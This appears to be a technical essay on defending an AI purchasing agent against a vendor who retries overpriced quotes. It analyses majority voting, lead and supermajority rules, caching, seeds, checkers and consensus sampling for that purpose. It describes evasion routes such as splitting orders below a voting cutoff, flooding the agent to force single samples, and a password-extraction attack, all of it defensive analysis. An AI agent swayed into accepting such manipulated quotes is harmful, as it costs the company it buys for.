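|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0013 | $0.014 | $0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.026 | $0.29 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.052 | $0.57 | $0.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.104 | $1.14 | $0.92 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same basic prices as Fable 5.2, $8 for input and $40 for output. The models may use different numbers of tokens for the same quote, so these are only rough comparisons.

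One Opus sample costs as much as 40 Haiku samples. If Haiku accepted the overpriced quote in 20% of its samples and Opus in 10%, a majority vote over 39 Haiku samples would accept it about once in 75,000 runs, while a single Opus sample would accept it once in ten. But a weaker model may have more decisions on which the exploitable answer is the most common one, and on those decisions extra samples would make that answer more likely to win.

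Shortening the reasoning also lets the agent draw more votes for the same money. OpenAI notes that lowering the reasoning effort setting in its interface can reduce the number of reasoning tokens. If the agent halves the length of its chains, it can draw 21 votes for about the cost of 11 long ones. With 11 long chains at p = 0.1, q is 0.03%. If the shorter chains raise p to 0.15, 21 votes lower q to 0.007%. If they raise p to 0.2, q rises to 0.1%, and the company would have done better with fewer, longer chains.

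Running a separate search for each vote costs more, but it protects against one outdated price list skewing every vote. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. One search and three pages add about $0.04 to each Opus vote, or $0.44 to a run of eleven, which nearly doubles the run's price.

### How long the vote takes

If the agent draws all its votes in parallel, the run takes as long as the slowest vote, which can take much longer than a typical one. *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 64 reasoning chains in which a chain could be six times as long as the shortest correct one. If one vote in 20 takes more than a minute, at least one of eleven will take that long in 43% of runs (1 − 0.95^11).

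The agent can act as soon as six of the eleven chains agree, without waiting for the slower ones. At p = 0.1, this usually happens when the sixth or seventh chain finishes. The company should still hide the exact timing from the vendor.

*Slim-SC* saves time by comparing chains while the model writes them and dropping one of any two that become very similar. This reduced delay by up to 45% in Hong and colleagues' tests, without a loss of accuracy overall. It is risky as a defense, because the vote is supposed to measure how many chains are similar. Suppose eight chains are heading for "reject" and three for "accept". If the method drops six of the rejecting chains as near-duplicates and none of the accepting ones, "accept" wins by three votes to two.

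Early stopping saves tokens but can add delay, because the agent has to look at some votes before it requests more. *ATEST* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) compared a method that adds samples step by step with one that chooses the number in advance and draws them together. On GSM8K, the slowest 5% of queries took at least 1.08 seconds with the step-by-step method and at least 0.51 seconds when the samples were drawn together. The model was small, and a purchasing agent that writes 2,000 tokens per vote would take much longer with either method.

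A company that can wait for replies pays less. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of requests that do not need an immediate reply, which brings eleven uncached Opus votes down to $0.286. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts on eligible background requests of 30% with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour window. Slow replies also hinder a vendor who makes repeated attempts, unless the vendor submits many quotes at once. At eight hours each, 100 consecutive attempts would take 33 days.

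### Buying a parallel mode from a provider

Some commercial systems already use extra computation in parallel. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation when it answers. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that this setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

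GPT-6 Astra also has a "pro" mode. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to models, this mode uses the same underlying model with far more reasoning tokens. A typical request costs several times more and takes much longer. The mode is meant for hard problems with high stakes.

Such a mode may not protect a company the way a majority vote would. A system that samples in parallel could have a model choose the best-looking answer instead of taking a vote, and that model might choose a persuasive argument for accepting the quote even if it appeared in only one sample. To find out, the company would need to send the same bad quote many times and count the acceptances, which measures q directly whatever method the provider uses.

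### The break-even calculation

Suppose the company receives 1,000 honest requests for every resampler, and the resampler makes up to 100 attempts, stopping at the first success. The agent votes on every request because it cannot tell which ones come from the resampler. With uncached Opus prices and p = 0.1, the break-even loss can be calculated in five steps.

1. Without voting, the vendor succeeds after about 10 attempts. The agent handles 1,010 requests at $0.052 each, or $52.50 in total.
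2. With eleven votes, the vendor makes 98.5 attempts on average, because it usually runs out of attempts before it succeeds. The agent handles 1,098.5 requests at $0.572 each, or $628.
3. The extra compute costs about $576.
4. The vendor's chance of success falls from nearly 100% to 2.9%, so voting prevents 0.971 exploitations on average.
5. Voting therefore pays if one exploitation costs more than $576/0.971, or about $590.

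Prompt caching lowers the break-even loss to about $470. At GPT-6.2 Astra's uncached prices it is about $1,190.

The result also depends on what the vendor does after a sale. If it keeps submitting the same overpriced quote for all 100 attempts, it makes ten sales on average without voting and 0.03 with voting. Using eleven votes then saves money if each bad sale costs more than about $57. This calculation leaves out the benefit of correcting accidental mistakes on honest requests, which would lower the break-even loss further.

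Most of the $576 is spent on honest requests, so the break-even loss depends heavily on the share of resamplers, as the table shows. The last column assumes that the agent votes only on the 5% of requests where a mistake would cost the most, and that these include the resampler's quotes.

| Resamplers per 1,000 honest requests | Vote on every request | Vote on the costliest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $111 | $60 |
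| 1 | $593 | $84 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests | $5,400 | $325 |
| 1 in 100,000 requests | $54,000 | $2,700 |

If resamplers are rare, voting on every decision makes sense only for a company whose decisions are very expensive. Voting on the most expensive 5% of them is affordable in many more cases, but it gives vendors a reason to stay below the cutoff. If the agent votes only on orders above $500, a vendor can split a $10,000 order into 25 orders of $400. At p = 0.1, the vendor needs about 250 attempts to get all 25 accepted, compared with about 3,400 to get the single large order past eleven votes. The cutoff should therefore apply to a vendor's total orders over some period. Ordinary software should calculate that total, because a vendor might persuade the agent itself that an order is unimportant.

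### How many votes to buy

Eleven votes are better than one once the loss exceeds $593, but another number may be even cheaper. The best number minimizes the cost of compute plus the expected loss from exploitation. With one resampler per 1,000 honest requests and the same prices, the choices are as follows.

| Votes | Compute | Vendor succeeds within 100 attempts | Cheapest choice if one exploitation costs |
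|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $53 | 99.997% | below $450 |
| 7 | $396 | 24% | $450 to $760 |
| 9 | $513 | 8.5% | $760 to $2,060 |
| 11 | $628 | 2.9% | $2,060 to $5,970 |
| 13 | $743 | 1.0% | $5,970 to $17,600 |

Three and five votes are never the cheapest choice here. Three votes triple the cost, yet the vendor still succeeds 94% of the time. Against a vendor with 100 attempts, the company should either buy enough votes to stop most attacks or not use voting at all.

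Beyond nine votes, each extra pair costs about $115 and is worth buying only if the loss is about three times the loss that justified the previous pair. The best number of votes therefore grows with the logarithm of the loss. A lead rule, which stops the voting once one option is far enough ahead, can reduce the cost further. With a required lead of four, the agent draws five votes on average at p = 0.1, and the break-even loss falls to about $240 if the honest quotes are equally clear-cut.

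Decisions closer to a tie need far more votes. At p = 0.4, eleven votes hardly reduce the vendor's chance of success within 100 attempts. Reducing that chance to 3% takes about 290 votes, which cost $15 per request and raise the break-even loss to about $17,000.

### Smaller accuracy gains on stronger models

Self-consistency looks less useful than it once did if accuracy is the only aim. In 2022 it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 percentage points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports much smaller gains on Google's newer Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one chain. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, even with 20 chains.

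Loo concludes that extra chains are hard to justify on problems that models already solve reliably, and may add errors. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten chains and fell slightly beyond fifteen. This is only weak evidence that majority voting has the same problem. Loo had another model read the chains and identify the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model may have caused the decline. The Flash-Lite tests also used only 250 questions, so a change of 0.4 percentage points is a single question.

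In the same results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, so four in five errors disappeared, although accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. On a benchmark of 500 problems, that is at most eight problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. An error rate averaged over many problems does not give p for any one decision, but the arithmetic is similar for a resampler, who cares only about the remaining errors.

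Better models make voting less valuable for accuracy but cheaper as a defense. Suppose a stronger model lowers the purchasing agent's p from 0.1 to 0.01. Three votes then raise its accuracy on the overpriced quote from 99% to 99.97%, a gain of less than one percentage point for three times the price. They also raise the vendor's expected number of attempts from 100 to about 3,400, a level that took eleven votes with the weaker model. With one resampler per 1,000 honest requests, the break-even loss is about $190 instead of $590.

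### Who pays for the attempts

The company's cost per request grows in proportion to the number of votes, n, while the vendor's expected number of attempts, 1/q, grows exponentially with n when p is below one half. The table compares the two at p = 0.1, first if each request costs the vendor one cent and then if requests are free.

| Votes | Company's cost per request | Vendor's expected attempts | Vendor's expected cost at $0.01 per request | Company's compute over those attempts |
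|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.05 | 10 | $0.10 | $0.52 |
| 5 | $0.26 | 117 | $1.17 | $30 |
| 11 | $0.57 | 3,382 | $34 | $1,934 |
| 21 | $1.09 | 739,000 | $7,390 | $807,000 |

Going from 11 votes to 21 roughly doubles the company's cost per request and multiplies the number of attempts the vendor needs by more than 200. But if requests are free for the vendor, the company pays for every attempt. At 11 votes, a patient vendor could make the company spend $1,934 on compute before one bad sale goes through, which may be more than the sale would have cost it. When requests are free, voting therefore works only if the company also limits attempts.

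Even a small price per request can change the vendor's decision. Another attempt is worth making only if q times the vendor's profit from a sale exceeds the price of the request. Suppose a sale brings $100 in profit and each request costs one cent. An attempt against a single-sample agent returns $10 on average. Against eleven votes, the average return is about 3 cents, so trying is still worthwhile. Against thirteen, it is just below one cent, so a vendor who knows this won't start.

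Voting thus multiplies the deterrent effect of any fee by p/q, which is about 340 for eleven votes. An honest vendor who submits one quote pays the fee only once, so it has little effect on them. Deterrence fails if a dishonest vendor does not know the agent votes, or if it can send requests from accounts that somebody else pays for.

Voting is a much worse deal for the company if the vendor can choose among many products. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 across those products, the vendor needs only about 25 attempts to get a bad quote past 101 votes. The company pays $5.25 per request for the votes, or about $130 over the attack, while a fee of one cent per request costs the vendor 25 cents in total.

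### Requests that run up the bill

An agent that keeps voting until one option has a required lead spends the most on near-ties, which an attacker can send on purpose. With a required lead of six, a run costs $0.39 on average at p = 0.1 and $1.87 at an exact tie. Protecting decisions at p = 0.4 requires a lead of 29, and a tie then takes 841 votes on average and costs $44.

A certificate that requires no knowledge of p can be far more expensive. At an error level of 0.00001, the long-run formula gives about 58,000 votes for a decision with p = 0.49, or $3,000 for one request. A competitor, or someone with a grudge against the company, could impose this cost by submitting hard-to-judge quotes without ever trying to complete a sale.

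The company can prevent this by capping the number of votes. With a cap of 101, a request costs at most $5.25, and 100 requests cost at most $525. The agent must then decline when it reaches the cap, because if it acted on whichever answer was ahead, resamplers could again exploit near-ties by retrying until they got the answer they wanted.

When a company runs a model on its own hardware, a vote uses more energy if the machine is busy. In tests by Kashaniyan and Jannesari, four samples for a GSM8K question used 121.7 joules on an idle graphics processor and 455.6 joules on one that was busy with other work. Their system therefore draws fewer samples under heavy load. On GSM8K, the average fell from 2.09 samples per question when the processor was idle to exactly one when it was busiest.

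That saves energy on ordinary questions, but it would switch off the defense at predictable times. A vendor could submit its quotes at the busiest time of day, or flood the agent with requests to create the load itself, and the agent would then decide from single samples with p = 0.1. Under heavy load, the agent should postpone high-stakes decisions and keep the number of votes unchanged. Another version of the system refused to answer 42.4% of the GSM8K questions at the highest load because it predicted that they would not fit its energy budget. The test counted each refusal as a failure, but a purchasing agent can return to a postponed quote in the evening, and the delay harms the company much less than a bad purchase would.

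## Would another rule protect as well for less?

Eleven votes reduce the purchasing agent's chance of accepting the overpriced quote from 10% to 0.03%, at up to eleven times the price of one sample. Several cheaper rules stop a vendor who repeats an identical quote, but most of them fail if the vendor changes the wording. A vote that makes acceptance harder than rejection is the best value on this quote. It protects better than eleven votes and needs only about 2.5 votes on average.

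### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the agent takes the most likely token at every step, so it needs only one sample. But the answer it repeats may not be the one it would give most often at a higher temperature.

Suppose 15% of the agent's samples open with the vendor's claimed shortage, and 17 other openings appear in 5% each. Samples that open with the shortage accept the quote 60% of the time, and the others about 1.2% of the time. Then p is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.012, or about 0.1, as before. At temperature zero, however, the agent always opens with the shortage and will probably accept on the vendor's first attempt, although nine in ten samples reject the quote.

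This problem has two causes. First, choosing the best token at each step does not maximize the probability of the whole text, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low temperature likewise favors tokens that are likely now, without regard to what tends to follow them. Second, even the most probable text can end in a minority answer, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it.

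*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how often four models solved individual questions at different temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples at each. On some easy questions, the models usually succeeded with a little randomness but appeared to fail without any. The lowest temperature tested was 0.075, so the result at zero is inferred from the shape of the curves.

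*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) proves that majority voting can be far more accurate than taking the most likely step each time. In its simplified problem, a model must infer d coefficients from a few examples. Taking the most likely step finds the right coefficients with probability at most 1/2^(d−1) + 2/d, which is about 10% for 20 coefficients. A majority vote with enough reasoning steps finds them with probability at least 1 − 1/2^(d−1), which is more than 99.999% for 20 coefficients.

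The gap disappears if the agent answers with a single token and no reasoning, because the most likely token is then the modal answer. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that, under a stated condition, temperature zero is optimal for questions about images, where most answers are a letter, a number or a single word. The single-token argument does not apply to a purchasing agent that reasons before it answers.

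### Why identical requests still get different answers

Earlier evidence showed that verdicts can change even at temperature zero. Ayyagari could only suggest a cause, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) isolated one. In its experiment, a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

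The rounding differences described earlier arose because the server's load changes the size of each batch, the group of requests it processes together. When the researchers replaced the low-level routines (kernels) with versions that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

This repeatability slows the model, though much less than eleven votes would. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, a 62% increase. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

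The overhead can also slow other customers' requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and rewrites any part that does not match. More than half of requests needed no rewriting. A company could use such a system for purchasing decisions alone.

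Caching can also change an agent's answers, even when batch size is fixed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran agents with temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched exactly until the researchers let the server reuse stored work from earlier prompts, the same kind of caching that reduces the computation needed for voting. Qwen2.5-7B then took a different course in 37% of episodes, compared with runs that recomputed everything. When the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits, the figure rose to 82.5%. On math problems, caching made some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. A vendor who resubmits a quote may therefore get a new answer because the first attempt changed the cache.

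New software can bring the problem back. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, tested 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 gave results that depended on the batch.

### Stored answers and fixed seeds

The company can get exact repeatability more simply by storing the agent's answer to each quote and returning it whenever that quote arrives again. The vendor then gets one draw per distinct request. Storing answers takes very few resources and saves compute on repeats. But the first draw still succeeds with probability p, and a stored acceptance lets the vendor make the same sale again. The agent should therefore vote before it stores an answer.

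A fixed seed has a similar effect and needs no record of past answers. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same seed and the same request should produce the same sample. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding does not control numerical differences between servers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but can significantly change the text when probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

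A vote also adds no protection if all eleven chains in a run accidentally use the same seed, because the chains are then identical and q equals p. The agent should compute a separate seed for each vote from the request, the vote's number and a secret key. Without the key, a vendor with a copy of the model could search in advance for a request that gets a favorable decision.

Neither method stops a vendor who rewrites the quote. The company can reduce this problem by storing each decision under the item, quantity and price instead of the exact text. It can also let a rejection cover all higher prices for the same order, so the vendor must lower the price to get a new decision. Stored rejections must expire, because a price that is too high today may be fair next month.

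### Limits on attempts

A limit on attempts also covers reworded quotes if the company can recognize that they come from the same vendor. But halving the number of attempts at most halves the vendor's chance of success, because the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is at most the chance in the first five plus the chance in the last five. At p = 0.1, cutting the limit from ten attempts to five lowers the vendor's chance only from 65% to 41%.

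The table compares these defenses for a vendor who wants to make 100 attempts, assuming that rewording leaves p at 0.1 and gives a fresh draw.

| Defense | One attempt | 100 identical quotes | 100 reworded quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10% | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| One sample, answer stored | 10% | 10% | 99.997% |
| One sample, limit of 5 attempts | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| Eleven votes | 0.03% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
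| Eleven votes, answer stored | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| Eleven votes, limit of 5 attempts | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Stored answers and limits on attempts work best combined with voting, which makes the first attempt less likely to succeed. A strict limit can block an honest vendor who is correcting a mistake in a quote. A dishonest vendor can get around the limit by opening new accounts, though counting attempts per item across all accounts makes this harder.

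### Requiring more than a majority

The agent can also require a *supermajority*, more votes than a simple majority, before it accepts. If it requires all five votes, q is p⁵. At p = 0.4, q is 0.01, compared with 0.32 under a simple majority.

Requiring all five samples to agree also blocks many good offers. If each sample favors a good offer with probability 0.9, all five favor it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The table shows how several rules handle good and bad offers. The figures in the last column are for an agent that stops sampling as soon as the result is certain.

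| Votes needed to accept | Bad quote accepted, p = 0.1 | Bad quote accepted, p = 0.4 | Good offer accepted | Average votes, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 32% | 99.1% | 3.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.7% | 92% | 2.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 59% | 1.1 |
| 6 of 11 | 0.03% | 25% | 99.97% | 6.7 |
| 8 of 11 | 0.0001% | 2.9% | 98% | 4.4 |
| 15 of 21 | practically 0% | 0.36% | 99.7% | 7.8 |

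Unanimity requires few votes on bad quotes because the first rejection ends the vote. With more votes, the agent can protect itself at p = 0.4 and still accept nearly all good offers, as long as the share of votes required to accept is well above 0.4 and well below 0.9.

A supermajority also helps in some cases where a simple majority backfires. The agent discussed earlier rejects in 45% of its samples and places orders of various sizes in the other 55%. A simple majority of 21 votes on whether to buy would favor buying 68% of the time. Requiring 15 votes to buy lowers that to 10%.

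Raising the cutoff moves near-ties but does not remove them. When 15 of 21 votes are required, they occur where p is about 0.69 instead of one half. In the earlier example, where p is one half at a price of $100 and falls by two percentage points for each extra dollar, the near-tie moves to about $90.50. The vendor can still search for the cutoff, but will earn about $9.50 less by finding it. An honest vendor who asks $95 will usually lose the sale.

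### Rejecting sooner than accepting

The lead rule can also treat the two answers differently. Suppose the agent accepts when "accept" is a votes ahead and rejects when "reject" is b votes ahead. Let r = (1−p)/p, and let S be the current lead of "accept".

1. The next vote changes r^S to r^(S+1) with probability p and to r^(S−1) with probability 1−p. The average of the two is again r^S.
2. The average of r^S therefore stays at its starting value of 1 until the run ends, so q × r^a + (1−q) × r^(−b) = 1.
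3. Solving for q gives

q = (1 − r^(−b))/(r^a − r^(−b)).

With a = 4 and b = 2, the agent accepts the overpriced quote 0.015% of the time, half as often as with a majority of eleven, and draws 2.5 votes on average. Requiring a lead of four in both directions gives almost the same q but takes 5.0 votes. With a = 4 and b = 2, the agent accepts the good offer 98.8% of the time and draws 4.9 votes on average.

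For harder quotes, the company can raise a. With a = 10 and b = 2, q at p = 0.4 is 1%, as low as with five unanimous votes, but the agent still accepts 98.8% of good offers. It draws an average of 9.4 votes for the bad quote and 12.3 for the good one. At an exact tie, q = b/(a+b), which is 17% for this rule, so a vendor who finds a near-tie needs about six attempts to get it accepted.

### Defaults and human review

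A purchasing agent that reaches its maximum number of votes without a clear result, or without a certificate for "accept", should decline. More generally, the default should be the answer that gives an outsider nothing to exploit, so an agent that decides which invoices to inspect should inspect by default.

Referring close votes to a person can save good offers that a strict rule would reject. Suppose the agent draws 21 votes, accepts if at least 15 favor accepting, rejects if at most six do, and refers the quote otherwise. It refers about one in 300 quotes at p = 0.1 and the same share of good offers, but 80% of quotes at p = 0.4.

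The reviewer can be easier to get past than the vote. If a busy reviewer approves 2% of the bad quotes, the vendor's chance of approval per attempt at p = 0.4 is 0.36% from the vote plus 1.6% from the reviewer. A vendor who submits 100 such quotes also creates about 80 reviews. The company should therefore show reviewers any earlier quotes for the same item and store their decisions. A reviewer who sees the same quote for the third time is also likely to notice the attack.

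### Checkers that can send an answer back

Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, proposed a different use of votes. One model generates a response, and several copies of a checker vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the generator writes new responses until one passes.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks with six checkers:

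- **A math problem with a misleading user.** The user insisted on a wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. With checkers, 15.6% of approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.
- **A customer-service bot with a secret password.** An attack made GPT-3.5 reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. With checkers, 3.2% of approved responses revealed it.

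(The 2026 version gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three. The 2024 version regenerates after four disapprovals, which is the same as requiring three approvals.)

Unlike majority voting, the method does not require most answers to be good. If 62% of the generator's answers are bad but checkers approve good answers more often than bad ones, most approved answers can still be good.

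The measured approval rates allow a rough comparison. On the math task, each checker approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. A requirement of four approvals out of six would pass 79.6% of correct answers and 1.9% of wrong ones. If these rates applied to the purchasing agent, the final answer at p = 0.1 would be an acceptance with probability

0.1 × 0.019/(0.1 × 0.019 + 0.9 × 0.796) = 0.26%.

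A majority of seven votes gives nearly the same protection. Checking an answer took 29% as much compute as generating one, so the checkers would use as much compute as about 3.8 samples instead of seven. At p = 0.6, they would reduce bad acceptances to 3.4%, while seven votes would raise them to 71%.

The purchasing agent could use even fewer samples by checking only acceptances and declining when a check fails. On the overpriced quote, this would take about 1.2 samples and give a q of 0.19%. But the agent would accept only 72% of good offers.

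These figures rest on the assumption that all bad responses are equally easy to detect. Watts and Sokol found that some bad responses passed the checkers much more often than others. When they allowed for this in their estimates, each tenfold reduction in failures took roughly 10 to 13 times the resources of an unchecked response, instead of about four times. They prove that failures become arbitrarily rare only if the response with the highest approval rate is safe. A persuasive quote could give an unsafe response the highest approval rate, because the checkers read the vendor's arguments too.

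### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus sampling*, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, protects against the possibility that some models in a group are unsafe or even malicious. It works as follows with three models, of which the company trusts any two:

1. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It looks up the probability that each of the three models gives to this answer.
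3. It returns the answer with probability equal to the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to R times, and then abstains.

Suppose two models accept the overpriced quote 10% of the time and an attacker has altered the third to accept it 90% of the time. Each round then returns "accept" with probability 0.1, the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it, and "reject" with probability 0.5, where the two lowest are 0.1 and 0.9. With R = 1, the system accepts 10% of the time and abstains 40% of the time, while with R = 5 it accepts 16% and abstains 1%.

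The altered model cannot take over the decision. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest models, of which there are two here. But the method does not reduce the safe models' own 10% risk, so a vendor with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Kalai and colleagues also warn that risk may accumulate over repeated use. The method also needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to obtain when a model reaches the same answer through many chains of reasoning.

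### Algorithms that give the same answer twice

In 2011, the computer scientists Gat and Goldwasser introduced what researchers now call *pseudodeterministic* algorithms, which use randomness but almost always return the same answer to the same input. For example, a program that finds a large prime number by testing random candidates will usually return a different prime each time, whereas a pseudodeterministic program would nearly always return the same one.

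Majority voting makes the purchasing agent pseudodeterministic on clear decisions, but no number of votes does so at an exact tie.

*Replicability*, which Impagliazzo and colleagues defined in 2022, offers a way to handle ties. An algorithm is replicable if two runs with fresh samples from the same source and the same internal random choices probably give exactly the same result. For the purchasing agent, the fresh samples are the votes, and the shared random choice can be the cutoff for acceptance.

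Suppose the agent draws a cutoff uniformly between 50% and 80% for each request. It computes the cutoff from the request and a secret key, so the same request always gets the same cutoff. A vendor may know that p is one half, but the secret cutoff is probably some distance above that, and in that case the agent will reject the quote every time.

The remaining risk depends on how much the share of acceptances varies between runs. With 401 votes, its standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. The highest share in 100 runs is on average 2.5 standard deviations above one half, or 56.3%. The vendor succeeds if the cutoff is below that highest share, and the probability of this is about 6.3/30, or 21%. With a fixed cutoff of one half, the vendor would almost certainly succeed.

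| Votes | Vendor succeeds at p = 0.5, one attempt | Vendor succeeds at p = 0.5, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6.6% | 42% |
| 401 | 3.3% | 21% |
| 1,601 | 1.7% | 10% |

Halving the risk takes four times as many votes, so this defense needs a lot of computation. It can also be unfair to honest vendors. If 70% of samples favor a good offer, the cutoff is above 70% for one request in three, and resubmitting that request will rarely help.

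A vendor who rewords the request gets a new cutoff. If p is 0.55, about one cutoff in six is below p, so the vendor needs only about six versions on average to get one that low. The company can prevent this by computing the cutoff from the item, quantity and price range instead of the wording. The vendor must then change the offer itself to get a new cutoff.
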